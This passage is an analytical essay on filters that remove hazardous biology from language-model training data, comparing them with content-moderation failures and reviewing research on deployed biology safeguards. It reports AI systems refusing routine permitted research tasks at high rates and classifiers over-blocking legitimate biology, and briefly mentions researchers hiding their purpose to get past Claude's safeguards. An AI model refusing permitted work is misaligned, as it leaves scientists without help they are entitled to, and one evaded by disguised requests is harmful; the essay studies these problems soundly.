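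Willner also accepts that the method works only where people can largely agree on what a policy means, and that a rule against anything that "feels creepy" may be too vague for a machine. Palla and colleagues worry that platforms will respond by dropping rules that models can't apply, even when those rules serve their users well. Facebook faced the same temptation with human reviewers, and chose concrete rules, like one about orange hats, over subjective ones, like one about ugly clothes. A platform can keep a rule that needs judgement by sending doubtful posts to people, but it must then pay for the reviewers that the model was supposed to replace.

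## Filters built to remove hazardous biology from training data

Platforms can send doubtful posts to a reviewer, but pretraining datasets are usually too large for this because they can contain hundreds of millions of documents. The best documented filter for hazardous biology instead uses a word list and a classifier. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) describes how researchers at EleutherAI, an AI research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built it.

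The filters were built to make open-weight models safer. Anyone can download and modify these models, so if a developer trains one to refuse dangerous questions, other people can usually undo this with a little more training. A model that never learned hazardous biology should be harder to misuse, because someone would first have to teach it the material.

### A benchmark in place of a policy

O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about virology and related subjects, instead of writing a definition of hazardous knowledge. The questions test "proxy" knowledge, which is fairly harmless itself but related to knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The filter was meant to remove whatever a model would need to know to answer the questions. The researchers accept that anyone releasing a real product would have to define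 hazardous knowledge carefully, and say they did not attempt to do so.

Using a proxy let the researchers publish more. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter summary of the work, explains that they could be fairly open about their data and results because the proxy knowledge was not unsafe in itself.

The benchmark's makers also supplied two collections of labelled documents. One has 24,453 papers containing proxy knowledge, including papers used to write the questions. The other has 66,360 papers on general biology, with sensitive topics excluded by a keyword search. The keywords were not published, so the definition of ordinary biology already depended partly on an undisclosed word list before O'Brien and colleagues made their own.

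### Building the word list

The researchers gave 15,231 of the proxy papers to Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, and had it extract scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. They then had the model judge whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. They kept only terms with at least 40% of their occurrences across the two collections in proxy papers, which left 6,178 terms.

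The 40% rule allowed terms that were more common in general biology than in the target papers. A random sample of 100 terms from the list includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly". It also includes "coronaviruses", although Llama's instructions were to skip words that the COVID-19 pandemic had made common, such as "coronavirus".

The list flagged a document if it contained two or more of the terms. C4's filter needed only one word, which made it especially likely to remove long pages. On the same assumptions as in the C4 example, with n words that each have a chance p of being listed, the two-term rule gives

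probability of a flag = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

If p is 1 in 10,000, requiring a second term cuts the probability that chance matches will flag a 430-word page from 4% to about 0.1%. For a 10,000-word report, the probability falls only from 63% to 26%.

### What the accuracy figures measured

O'Brien and colleagues tested the list on two sets of documents that they had not used to build it.

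| Test set | Target documents | Other documents | Recall | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Papers and rewritten papers | 9,782 | 12,884 | 98.0% | 58.3% |
| The same, plus web pages | 10,809 | 19,521 | 98.2% | 44.0% |

The first set mostly contains scientific papers and versions of them that a language model rewrote as lectures, exams and articles. The second adds web pages that Llama labelled.

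Neither set is a random sample of the web. Target documents make up 43% of the first and 36% of the second, and they are presumably much rarer online. All the web pages in the second set came from pages the list had already flagged, so every target page among them counted as a true positive and every other page as a false positive. Adding these 1,027 target pages and 6,637 other pages to the first set's results reproduces the second set's recall and precision almost exactly.

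The 98% recall therefore measures how well the list matched papers similar to those it came from. Neither test included web pages that the list had let through, so the tests can't show how often it missed relevant ones.

The labelled web pages give a rough idea of the list's precision on real data. Llama labelled about 75,000 flagged pages, most of which the researchers used to train the classifier, and marked 11.4% as containing proxy knowledge. This standard was generous, because the researchers had told Llama to mark borderline pages and to lean towards marking technical text about COVID.

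### One removal in nine

The main training data consisted of about 410 million web documents. The list alone removed 8.42% of them, or 34.5 million. Adding a second stage, in which a classifier scored each flagged document and removed only those above 0.5, reduced the removals to 0.94%, or 3.9 million. That is about one in nine of the documents the list alone removed (0.94 / 8.42 = 11%).

The other eight in nine may not all have been mistakes, because the classifier also makes errors. The researchers did not measure its accuracy on the real training data because labelling enough documents would have been too difficult. The classifier was also trained partly on Llama's labels, so its close agreement with Llama's figure of one in nine is weak confirmation.

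The share of flags the classifier upholds also depends heavily on its threshold. The list flagged 9.36% of the documents used in annealing, a final training stage with more scientific text. The classifier upheld 22% of those flags at a threshold of 0.5 and 53% at the researchers' usual threshold of 0.0105.

O'Brien and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the annealing documents. If the scores were true probabilities, that threshold would be optimal only if missing a target document were about 94 times as bad as removing a harmless one. The researchers did not make that calculation, but they said they preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

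Published examples of text that the two-stage filter removed from the annealing data include a news report about oil prices, a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID, a translation exercise that mentions drought monitoring, and a question about protecting software from reverse engineering. The filter also removed ordinary medical texts, including a paper on Crohn's disease and an article about combining antibiotics.

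The researchers say that non-technical writing about the pandemic was a common source of mistakes and that their false positive rates were probably high. They suggest that the classifier may have handled translation exercises poorly because it was trained only on English. They expect better engineering to make the filter more precise, which is plausible for the basketball tournament. But the paper on Crohn's disease discusses whether microbes cause the disease, so somebody would first have to decide whether the filter should remove it.

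### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered data. They first had to fix the benchmark, because always choosing the longest answer would score 46%. They dropped 405 questions that three other language models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a "cloze" version, in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. Random guessing would score 25% on either version.

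| Main training | Annealing | Proxy knowledge, multiple choice | Proxy knowledge, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| List | List | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| List | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

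MMLU is a general exam covering 57 subjects. The average also includes three tests of reading and common sense.

All the filters greatly reduced proxy knowledge, and using the classifier throughout worked about as well as using the list alone. The documents the classifier cleared therefore seem to have taught the models little that the benchmark tests. The researchers also trained and released a model with the 0.5 threshold, which removed far fewer documents. They left it out of their main experiments, so those experiments don't show whether removing 3.9 million documents would have been enough or whether some of the other 30 million also had to be removed.

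These scores are probably a best case for the filter, because the documents used to define its target included papers on which the benchmark's questions were based. The effect would probably be smaller for other kinds of hazardous knowledge, or for the same knowledge in a very different form.

The general scores changed little. Most of the apparent gain in the third row came from one test, in which models predict the last word of a passage, so the gain is weak evidence that filtering improved the model.

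The effect on ordinary biology is less clear. The researchers tested high-school and college biology separately but published the scores only as a chart, and when they say they observed no damage, they are referring to unrelated abilities. They left virology out of the ordinary biology questions because it overlapped too much with the proxy benchmark. A serious loss in biology could also barely show up in the overall MMLU score. If all 57 subjects counted equally, a ten-point drop in four biology subjects would lower it by only 0.7 points.

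The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge, including up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of related text. Earlier safeguards had failed after several hundred steps or fewer. But filtering did not stop a model from using relevant information supplied in its prompt, for example by a search tool. A second safeguard, applied after pretraining to disrupt the model's processing of such material, reduced this problem but failed when the researchers combined further training with supplied text.

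### Removing words instead of documents

A filter that removes whole documents can discard a lot of harmless text because of a single passage. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite the C4 findings as a reason to filter individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to remove it without harming the models' knowledge of biology.

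One of the two methods tested lets the model read the medical tokens without learning to predict them. The other replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model can't read them either. The first method keeps the surrounding sentence intact, but it may let the model learn something from the medical tokens it reads.

The researchers labelled the training examples using a tool that breaks down another language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable subjects. They found 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that a phrase like "insert the catheter" would be labelled as a whole. They trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to score the full training set.

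For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens harmed a model's knowledge of biology less than removing documents did. The benefit grew with model size. An unfiltered model needed 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with hidden tokens, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

These ratios make the practical difference look larger than it was on exams. The largest models trained on either kind of filtered data scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering also slightly lowered scores in biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep, but not in more distant subjects.

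When the researchers deliberately flipped some of the classifier's outputs, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold could make up for a poor classifier if the model was large enough, but it also harmed performance on other subjects. Classifiers trained on one label per document or sentence were only slightly worse at picking out medical tokens than those trained on more detailed labels.

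In the experiments with toxic text, filtering made models worse at recognising abuse. But after training to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. It was worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily give it different rules for different medical fields.

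Medicine is easier to filter than dual-use biology because it can be defined by subject. Even if a filter removes fewer words, its developers still have to decide whether a dual-use passage should be removed at all. Rathi and Radford say such material is hard to filter correctly, and suggest that a company could offer a filtered model to the public and an unfiltered one to trusted users.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

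*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment with a wider target, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers compared several ways to find harmful documents. Some of these methods used a "constitution", a written description of the content to flag, which is closer to a written policy than a benchmark is.

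The researchers had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they used a language model to write some. The harmful documents were answers to questions from the WMDP benchmark, and the harmless ones were answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the constitution in its prompt, had the highest F1 score, 0.96. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94.

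Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on all the training data would have been too expensive, so the researchers used the small model, either alone or in a two-step filter with Claude. The two-step filter failed, since models trained on its output did slightly better on the harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that the test documents were too unlike real ones, and that examples may convey the boundary better than a prompt.

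The small model worked better alone. At the chosen threshold, filtering with it reduced accuracy on the harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, this removed a third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point advantage over chance. Accuracy in ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects that stricter filtering harmed most, did not drop significantly. But even the unfiltered model did poorly on the harmful questions, so the result may not carry over to a more capable model.

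Chen and colleagues also read samples of the flagged documents and found that they matched the target. But they don't report the filter's precision on the real data or the share of documents it removed.

It is unclear how much of this Anthropic uses in its products. Anthropic lists "deduplication and classification" among its methods for cleaning and filtering the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a 2026 model. "Classification" could refer to a filter for hazards, quality or both.

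OpenAI's *gpt oss*, which documents its 2025 open-weight models, says the company filtered hazardous biology out of their training data by reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. This avoids judging each document, but unless the cut is selective, it removes harmless and dangerous biology at the same rate.

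O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they tested the results. It is reasonable to keep the exact terms secret, since a list of hazardous topics could help someone who wants to cause harm. That reason applies less strongly to the share of documents removed or the effect on ordinary biology.

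### Other filters and alternatives

Filtering is simpler for biological models that learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of prose, because databases already record which organism a sequence comes from and nobody has to interpret text. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on models with up to 3 billion parameters. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, while narrower filters removed only proteins from certain groups of viruses. In one test, models predicted how mutations affect a protein. Increasing model size improved predictions for viral proteins only 36% as much in models trained without viral proteins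 as in unfiltered models. For other proteins, the improvement was 99% as large.

Even this clear rule did not match the hazard very well. Most of the drop in performance at predicting protein sequences was on human viruses outside the researchers' category of "pathogens of concern", and a single virus family accounted for much of it. The filtering was also cheap to undo, since training even the largest model on the removed sequences restored its performance for about $80 of computing time.

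*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) made filtering harder to undo by also training the model to be worse at medical text. With a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model's performance. The choice of target text matters even more with this method, because the model gets worse at whatever the developer includes.

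*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) keeps hazardous sentences in the training data but puts a marker before each one so that the model can learn to treat them differently. The reasoning is that hazardous and harmless biology share vocabulary and concepts, so neither keywords nor cruder methods of removal can separate them. Models trained this way kept 93% of the original model's MMLU score while doing worse on the hazardous questions. Someone still has to decide which sentences to mark, and the model still learns from the marked sentences. Chen and colleagues object to similar methods because a user may be able to extract the knowledge with a carefully written prompt.

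A filter can also remove whole subjects. In an experiment on Wikipedia articles, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compared a filter that removed only biology with a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. The stricter filter could catch biology in articles on neighbouring subjects, but only by removing those subjects too.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists precision, recall and side effects on other subjects among the unsolved problems of filtering, along with the question of whether larger models, which can learn from fewer examples, will need more extensive filters. Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a greater effect on larger models, as did Maiwald and colleagues, but their largest models had only 1.8 billion and 3 billion parameters, respectively. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if a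 sufficiently capable model can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

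## What the moderation cases predict for hazardous-knowledge filters

Outsiders have studied Perspective and the C4 word list for years. Filters for hazardous biology are newer, and their builders have published little about what the filters remove. The older cases suggest six faults to look for. The table gives the case behind each one and what published work on training filters shows so far.

| Prediction | Case behind it | Evidence from training filters |
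|---|---|---|
| The filter removes medicine, public health and biosecurity policy because they share words with the hazard | "Gay" in Perspective, "sex" in C4 | Confirmed for medicine and public health, missing for policy |
| The filter ignores exceptions for clinical and defensive work | Instagram's breast cancer posts | Missing |
| Labels are broader or narrower than the definition | Perspective's labelling scheme | Broad labels confirmed, size of the gap unknown |
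| A borrowed list brings its old purpose with it | C4's list, made for autocomplete | Partly confirmed |
| A filter and a test from the same source share errors | Perspective as filter and grader | Shared source confirmed, size of the effect unknown |
| Hazards described in plain words get through | Coded hatred in Perspective | Missing |

AI companies also run safeguards that block biology requests to a finished model. Users notice these safeguards, so there is much more evidence about them. The table omits them because they screen requests instead of training documents.

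### Medicine, public health and policy

Perspective treated "gay" as a sign of abuse, and the C4 blocklist removed pages about baby care. Both relied on words that often appear in abuse or pornography. The names of pathogens, drugs and laboratory methods likewise often appear in text about hazardous biology.

O'Brien and colleagues printed twelve documents that their filter removed from the annealing data, two chosen at random from each of six sources. Six are about medicine: Crohn's disease, hepatitis B, lung transplants, prostate cancer, amoxicillin and combinations of antibiotics. One explains a technical problem in gene sequencing, and one is a news article about the deadliest viruses. The other four are about oil prices, basketball, drought monitoring and software.

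Twelve documents are too few to estimate an error rate, and taking two from each source gives small sources too much weight. Most of the removed documents were scientific papers, which the researchers say were commonly about biomedicine, public health and virology. Nobody has published what share of all papers on a disease such as hepatitis B the filter removed, which is the figure that would matter most to a doctor.

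None of the twelve documents is about biosecurity policy. But a filter could remove such text without error, because the benchmark that defined its target includes a question about why historians and microbiologists find it hard to tell a natural epidemic from a deliberate attack. A policy paper on investigating outbreaks would help a model answer that question.

Long documents are probably the most likely to be wrongly removed, as they were in C4. The classifier can read only 8,192 tokens at a time, so O'Brien and colleagues split longer documents into chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. A 100,000-token textbook would be split into 13 chunks. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of chunks, independently, the textbook would have a 12% chance of removal.

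One experiment counts against the worst version of this prediction, that a keyword list must remove a whole field of research. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) describes applying keyword lists of increasing strictness to CORD-19, a collection of research papers about COVID-19 and related viruses. Stricter lists removed more papers, but a medium one kept most of the collection.

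### Exceptions for clinical and defensive work

Instagram's rules allowed breast cancer posts, but its classifier was trained on too few of them to distinguish them from other nudity. A hazardous-knowledge filter could make a similar error with a paper about a vaccine, which shares most of its vocabulary with a paper about the virus.

It is unclear whether training filters make this mistake, mainly because there are no written exceptions to test them against. O'Brien and colleagues did not define the boundary of hazardous knowledge, so the removal of a hepatitis paper does not contradict anything they wrote.

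The comparison with Instagram also needs adjusting because Instagram allows or forbids a photograph of a breast depending on why somebody posted it, while a training document teaches a model the same things whatever its author intended. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Instructions for growing that pathogen could help an attacker even if they come from a vaccine laboratory.

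A general exception for vaccine research would therefore let some hazardous text through. For training data, it makes more sense to define exceptions by content, such as clinical trial results or advice to patients. These should also be easier for a classifier to learn than Instagram's exception, since the evidence is in the document itself.

### Labels and borrowed lists

Perspective's labels were broader than its definition. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately made their labels broad, but without a written definition to compare the labels with, nobody can tell whether they were too broad.

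Rathi and Radford describe how labels can be too narrow. They want to remove whatever makes a model better at medicine, but their classifier detects medical knowledge, so it would miss any text that improves medical ability without containing medical facts. This gap can't have mattered much in their experiment, since the filtered models did so badly on medical exams. It could matter more for a skill such as planning or troubleshooting experiments, which a model can partly learn from harmless examples.

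C4's builders borrowed a list meant for search suggestions. O'Brien and colleagues made their own list, but took its terms from papers associated with a benchmark whose questions deliberately cover safer subjects near the hazard. One of the benchmark's six categories is viral vectors, which are viruses modified to carry genes into cells.

The effect is visible in the published sample of 100 terms. Three of them name variants of AAV, a virus that doctors use in gene therapy. Two others name an HIV drug and a commercial kit for extracting DNA from blood and tissue. Any two terms trigger a flag, so the list would flag a paper on beetle genetics that mentioned the kit and the word "bioinformatics". The classifier might then clear the paper, but the list-only version of the filter would remove it.

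### A filter and a test from the same papers

O'Brien and colleagues' design has some of the same weakness as using Perspective as both filter and grader, because their word list, classifier and benchmark all draw on one collection of papers. They also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a second test of 1,000 questions, but the questions came from abstracts in the same collection.

Researchers who test hazardous-knowledge filters take the fall in benchmark scores to near chance as a sign that the filter's recall is high enough. The fall is good evidence that the models didn't learn what the benchmark tests, but not that they didn't learn about other hazards, because the filter wasn't designed to catch those either.

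This evaluation is less circular than the one with Perspective, however, because experts wrote the benchmark's questions and answers, so the classifier's scores don't determine which answers are correct. The classifier and the benchmark cover the same subjects, but scoring a document incorrectly doesn't produce a matching error on the benchmark.

Such a test can be misleading. Claude did best on test documents written from benchmark questions, but Chen and colleagues' two-step filter, which used Claude, failed on real training data. Nobody has yet tested O'Brien and colleagues' models on hazardous knowledge from an unrelated source, so the size of the problem for those models is unknown.

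### Hazards in plain words

Perspective missed hateful comments that used unfamiliar or innocent-looking words. There is no comparable evidence for biology filters, because O'Brien and colleagues' accuracy tests included no web pages that their word list had let through.

This fault may matter less for biology than it did for hate speech. People can express hate in everyday words, but a text precise enough to help make a weapon will usually contain technical terms. The list came from English papers, though, so it would probably miss those terms in other languages.

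The nearest evidence comes from deployed safeguards. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested 16 combinations of a language model and the software that lets it use files and tools. They gave each one 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. One routine task, which resembles work on antivenoms, asks for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin. One fictional task asks for help producing a protein described in an attached file. The request doesn't name the protein, and only analysing the file reveals that it is toxic.

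The systems refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the concealed hazards. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than concealed hazards. Most refusals came from a filter the provider runs separately from the model. For GPT-5.5, this filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself refused 4%.

These results fit two of the predictions: that filters catch harmless text containing alarming words, and that they miss hazardous text that lacks such words. But the researchers built that contrast into the test. They wrote the concealed hazards to avoid obvious warning words, while many of the routine tasks contain terms such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion". The test is good evidence that the safeguards depend on wording, but it doesn't reliably measure how often real hazards get through.

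Wintermute and colleagues also found that systems that refused more of the routine tasks tended to refuse more of the concealed hazards, with a correlation of 0.91. They interpret this as a sign that surface wording triggers both kinds of refusal. But a provider's general strictness could produce the same correlation, because a low threshold for refusal leads to more refusals of everything.

Looking beyond a request's wording may help a little. When asked to judge whether a task was safe instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the concealed hazards, compared with 13% before. These figures come from few runs because the provider's filter had blocked so many requests.

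### Legitimate biology and deployed safeguards

One user of OpenAI's community forum also complained, in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, that the company's biology safeguards screen for certain words without accounting for the question's meaning. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle, one of Wintermute's co-authors, who in effect described bioengineering with frontier AI in May 2026 as a daily frustration. These individual complaints don't show how common the problem is, and people whose requests went through had no reason to complain.

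The best documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched with a classifier that deliberately blocked almost all biology requests. A less capable model answered them instead. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that the over-blocking became a running joke. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained it on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model.

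This supports the idea that detailed exceptions can repair a filter, as better training examples did for Perspective. The figure doesn't show how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes, a limitation it shares with Meta's count of breast cancer posts sent to reviewers. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but the announcement gives no rate.

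The change mainly helped with everyday health questions, education and clinical work. When it was announced, Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model. A virologist who objected to this disagreed with Anthropic's policy, so a more accurate classifier would not have helped.

Over-blocking isn't universal. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Fifteen experts wrote its 542 prompts, of which 144 are harmless, including some that ask safe questions about dangerous subjects. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Beam model responded properly to 97.2% of the harmless prompts, and the models it was compared with did so for 97.7% to 100%.

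The two benchmarks produce such different results partly because they test different things. BioTIER's harmless prompts are questions that its authors think no model should ever refuse. Wintermute and colleagues use routine tasks from real research that are somewhat dual-use, and don't claim that an ideal system would accept every one. Together, the results suggest that over-blocking is worse for professional research than for general questions.

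None of these percentages applies to training filters, because a deployed safeguard has to deal with hostile users and its operator can change it in weeks. The dependence on wording is more likely to carry over, since both kinds of filter often use classifiers trained on labelled text.

### Where the comparison fails

Many questions about hazards have technical answers. For example, experts can work out whether a laboratory method would succeed. SecureBio kept a prompt in BioTIER only if its reviewers reached a consensus. That would be a demanding standard for hate speech, because whether a remark is offensive depends on who hears it.

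There is less argument over what a text means in biology than in content moderation, but experts who agree about what a method does can still disagree about whether to withhold it. For this reason, BioTIER has a middle tier for research that should be open to verified scientists but not to the public. Wintermute and colleagues conclude from the wide range of refusal rates that providers have reached no consensus on how much research value to give up for safety.

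Filtering out knowledge may also work better than filtering out toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier models trained on data with toxic and other harmful text removed. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect that a model can be abusive without reading much abuse, but can't supply a precise fact it never learned. If they are right, the toxicity experiments underestimate what a biology filter can achieve, though they may still be a good guide to what it damages.

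Evasion is less of a problem for training filters. Meta had to worry about people writing "breast cancer" on pornography, and users of AI models try similar tricks. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes researchers who hid the purpose of their work to avoid triggering Claude's safeguards. People who write web pages seldom have a training filter in mind, so a builder can rely on simple signs that a page is harmless, such as the standard layout of a clinical trial report, with less risk that they were faked. Some web text does contain disguised words, such as the misspelt obscenities in C4, but the people who wrote them were probably trying to get past other filters.

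Training filters compare badly on appeals. Fable 5's users could complain about what it blocked, but a researcher whose paper is removed by a training filter gets no notice. Someone using the model may get a poor answer about hepatitis, but that could have many other causes. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their collection of filtered text as a precaution, so outsiders who want to inspect it would have to reconstruct it, as Dodge and colleagues did with C4.

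### What a threshold of 0.0105 implies

A missed hazard may do far more harm than a missed insult, which is a good reason for a low threshold. If O'Brien and colleagues' threshold of 0.0105 is read as a probability, it implies that one missed hazard is as bad as about 94 wrong removals.

The scores probably aren't true probabilities. About 34% of the classifier's training documents contained the target knowledge, compared with 11.4% of the flagged web pages that the language model labelled. Correcting for this difference in base rates gives

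true odds = (0.0105 / 0.9895) × (0.114 / 0.886) / (0.341 / 0.659) ≈ 0.0026.

These are odds of about 1 to 380, so the threshold would now imply that one miss is as bad as 380 wrong removals. The correction is rough because it assumes the scores were accurate on the training data and only the base rate changed. But if one adjustment can quadruple the ratio, the original ratio of 94 is a poor guide to how the researchers weighed the two harms.

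The cost rule also assumes that every mistake does a fixed amount of harm. This is reasonable for a platform, where each wrong removal affects a particular person, but a model can learn the same fact from many documents. Suppose 100 papers explain a fact and a model needs to read ten of them to learn it. If the fact is harmless, removing 50 of the papers does no damage, but removing 95 prevents the model from learning it. If the fact is hazardous, a filter has to remove at least 91 of the papers to keep the model from learning it.

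The right threshold therefore depends on how few examples a model needs to learn a subject, and some evidence suggests the number can be small. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from occasional phrases in English documents. Glarou and Jaggi found that their largest filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens of medical text, about the length of a novel, to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model. They supplied that text in concentrated form after pretraining, so the same amount scattered among a filter's misses might have less effect. O'Brien and colleagues' models also resisted learning from far more text, though they were tested on exam questions instead of prediction.

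### Removing too much on purpose

Because documents overlap so much, there is a reasonable case for removing too many. Rathi and Radford argue that a very strict filter can remove nearly all of the target text while leaving some text on every other subject, and that a large enough model can learn those subjects from what remains. Their experiments partly support this, although stricter filters still reduced performance on all subjects.

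A wrong removal can also be partly undone. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use a paper supplied in the prompt. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could train a filtered model on dual-use text for trusted users, without starting from scratch.

General exam scores barely fell for the models O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data, which also favours a strict filter. However, in one version they replaced the removed annealing documents with others that the word list had flagged and the classifier had cleared. This maintained the amount of scientific text, and a filter that deleted documents without replacing them might lower the scores more.

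C4's builders could have defended their list in much the same way, since the web is enormous and the list removed less than 8% of pages. But the losses fell heavily on particular subjects and dialects, and nobody measured them until outsiders rebuilt the corpus. Longpre and colleagues' later comparison with a classifier suggests that some of the removals had very little benefit.

The overlap between documents protects distant subjects such as botany much better than it protects vaccines or diagnostics. Papers on vaccines and diagnostics resemble the hazardous material, so a strict threshold will probably remove most of them too, leaving few for the model to learn from. Nobody has measured how this damage grows as a biology classifier gets worse. Glarou and Jaggi, for instance, did not vary the quality of their classifier.

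Anthropic reasoned that misuse of Fable 5 could be catastrophic and that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. That argument is sensible for a safeguard the company could soon narrow, but weaker for a training filter, whose mistakes stay in the model until somebody trains it further. Deliberate over-removal is easiest to defend when the target is narrow and the builder measures the damage to neighbouring subjects. BioTIER proposes excluding only its top tier, which it describes as a minute share of biomedical knowledge, from training data.

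### Checks to run before and after training

Dixon and colleagues' template test would be easy to adapt. A tester could write harmless passages with a blank, such as a hospital's advice to patients infected with a given pathogen, and fill the blank with each pathogen on the word list. Comparing the removal rates would show which names trigger removal even in harmless text. The passages should be as long as real web pages, because a filter that removes text only when it contains two listed terms will pass most single sentences.

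Marshall and colleagues varied the tone, length and framing of BioTIER's prompts to catch models that rely on words like "dangerous", and biology templates should vary in the same ways. Templates can't replace real documents, though, as Jigsaw found with Perspective.

The builder should therefore also audit the removed text by having people who haven't seen the classifier's scores label a random sample of it. A sample of 1,000 documents would be enough to estimate precision to within about three percentage points. The difficulty of labelling their real data deterred O'Brien and colleagues, but labelling this sample is a fairly small part of that job. Their computing contract for pretraining was worth $476,000, so a few weeks of expert labelling would add only modestly to the cost.

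Misses are harder to find. If one in 10,000 documents the filter kept were hazardous, a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. An auditor would do better to sample where misses are most likely, such as pages with exactly one listed term or pages that scored just below the threshold.

Each exception also needs its own sample, as breast cancer posts did on Instagram. Tests on the finished model should cover virology and medical genomics, which O'Brien and colleagues left out of their test of ordinary biology. Damage is most likely to appear in these fields, so a builder could ask clinicians to write questions about diagnosing and treating the relevant diseases.

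Hartmann and colleagues recommend recording a citable version of every measuring tool, after their experience with Perspective's unannounced changes. They point to EleutherAI's software for evaluating language models, where contributors raise a test's version number and record the reason whenever a change makes new results incomparable with old ones. For a training filter, the record should cover the written definition, labelling instructions, word list, classifier and threshold. It should also identify every removed document, so the builder can restore the right ones after correcting a mistake.

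Hartmann and colleagues also want auditors who are independent of a tool's maintainers, and a published response to each fault they find. Biology filters could be audited this way without making the removed text public. Wintermute and colleagues published two example tasks and kept the full set under restricted access, and a filter's builder could give auditors similar restricted access to the removed text.

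Finally, someone other than the filter's builders should write the test of what the model knows. BioTIER is a promising start because its experts wrote every prompt by hand, but it measures what a model refuses, so it would need new questions about knowledge. Its categories are also meant to help developers choose what to exclude from training. If a developer bases the filter on these categories, a different group of experts should write the test without seeing them. Otherwise, any hazard the categories omit will be missing from both the filter and the test.
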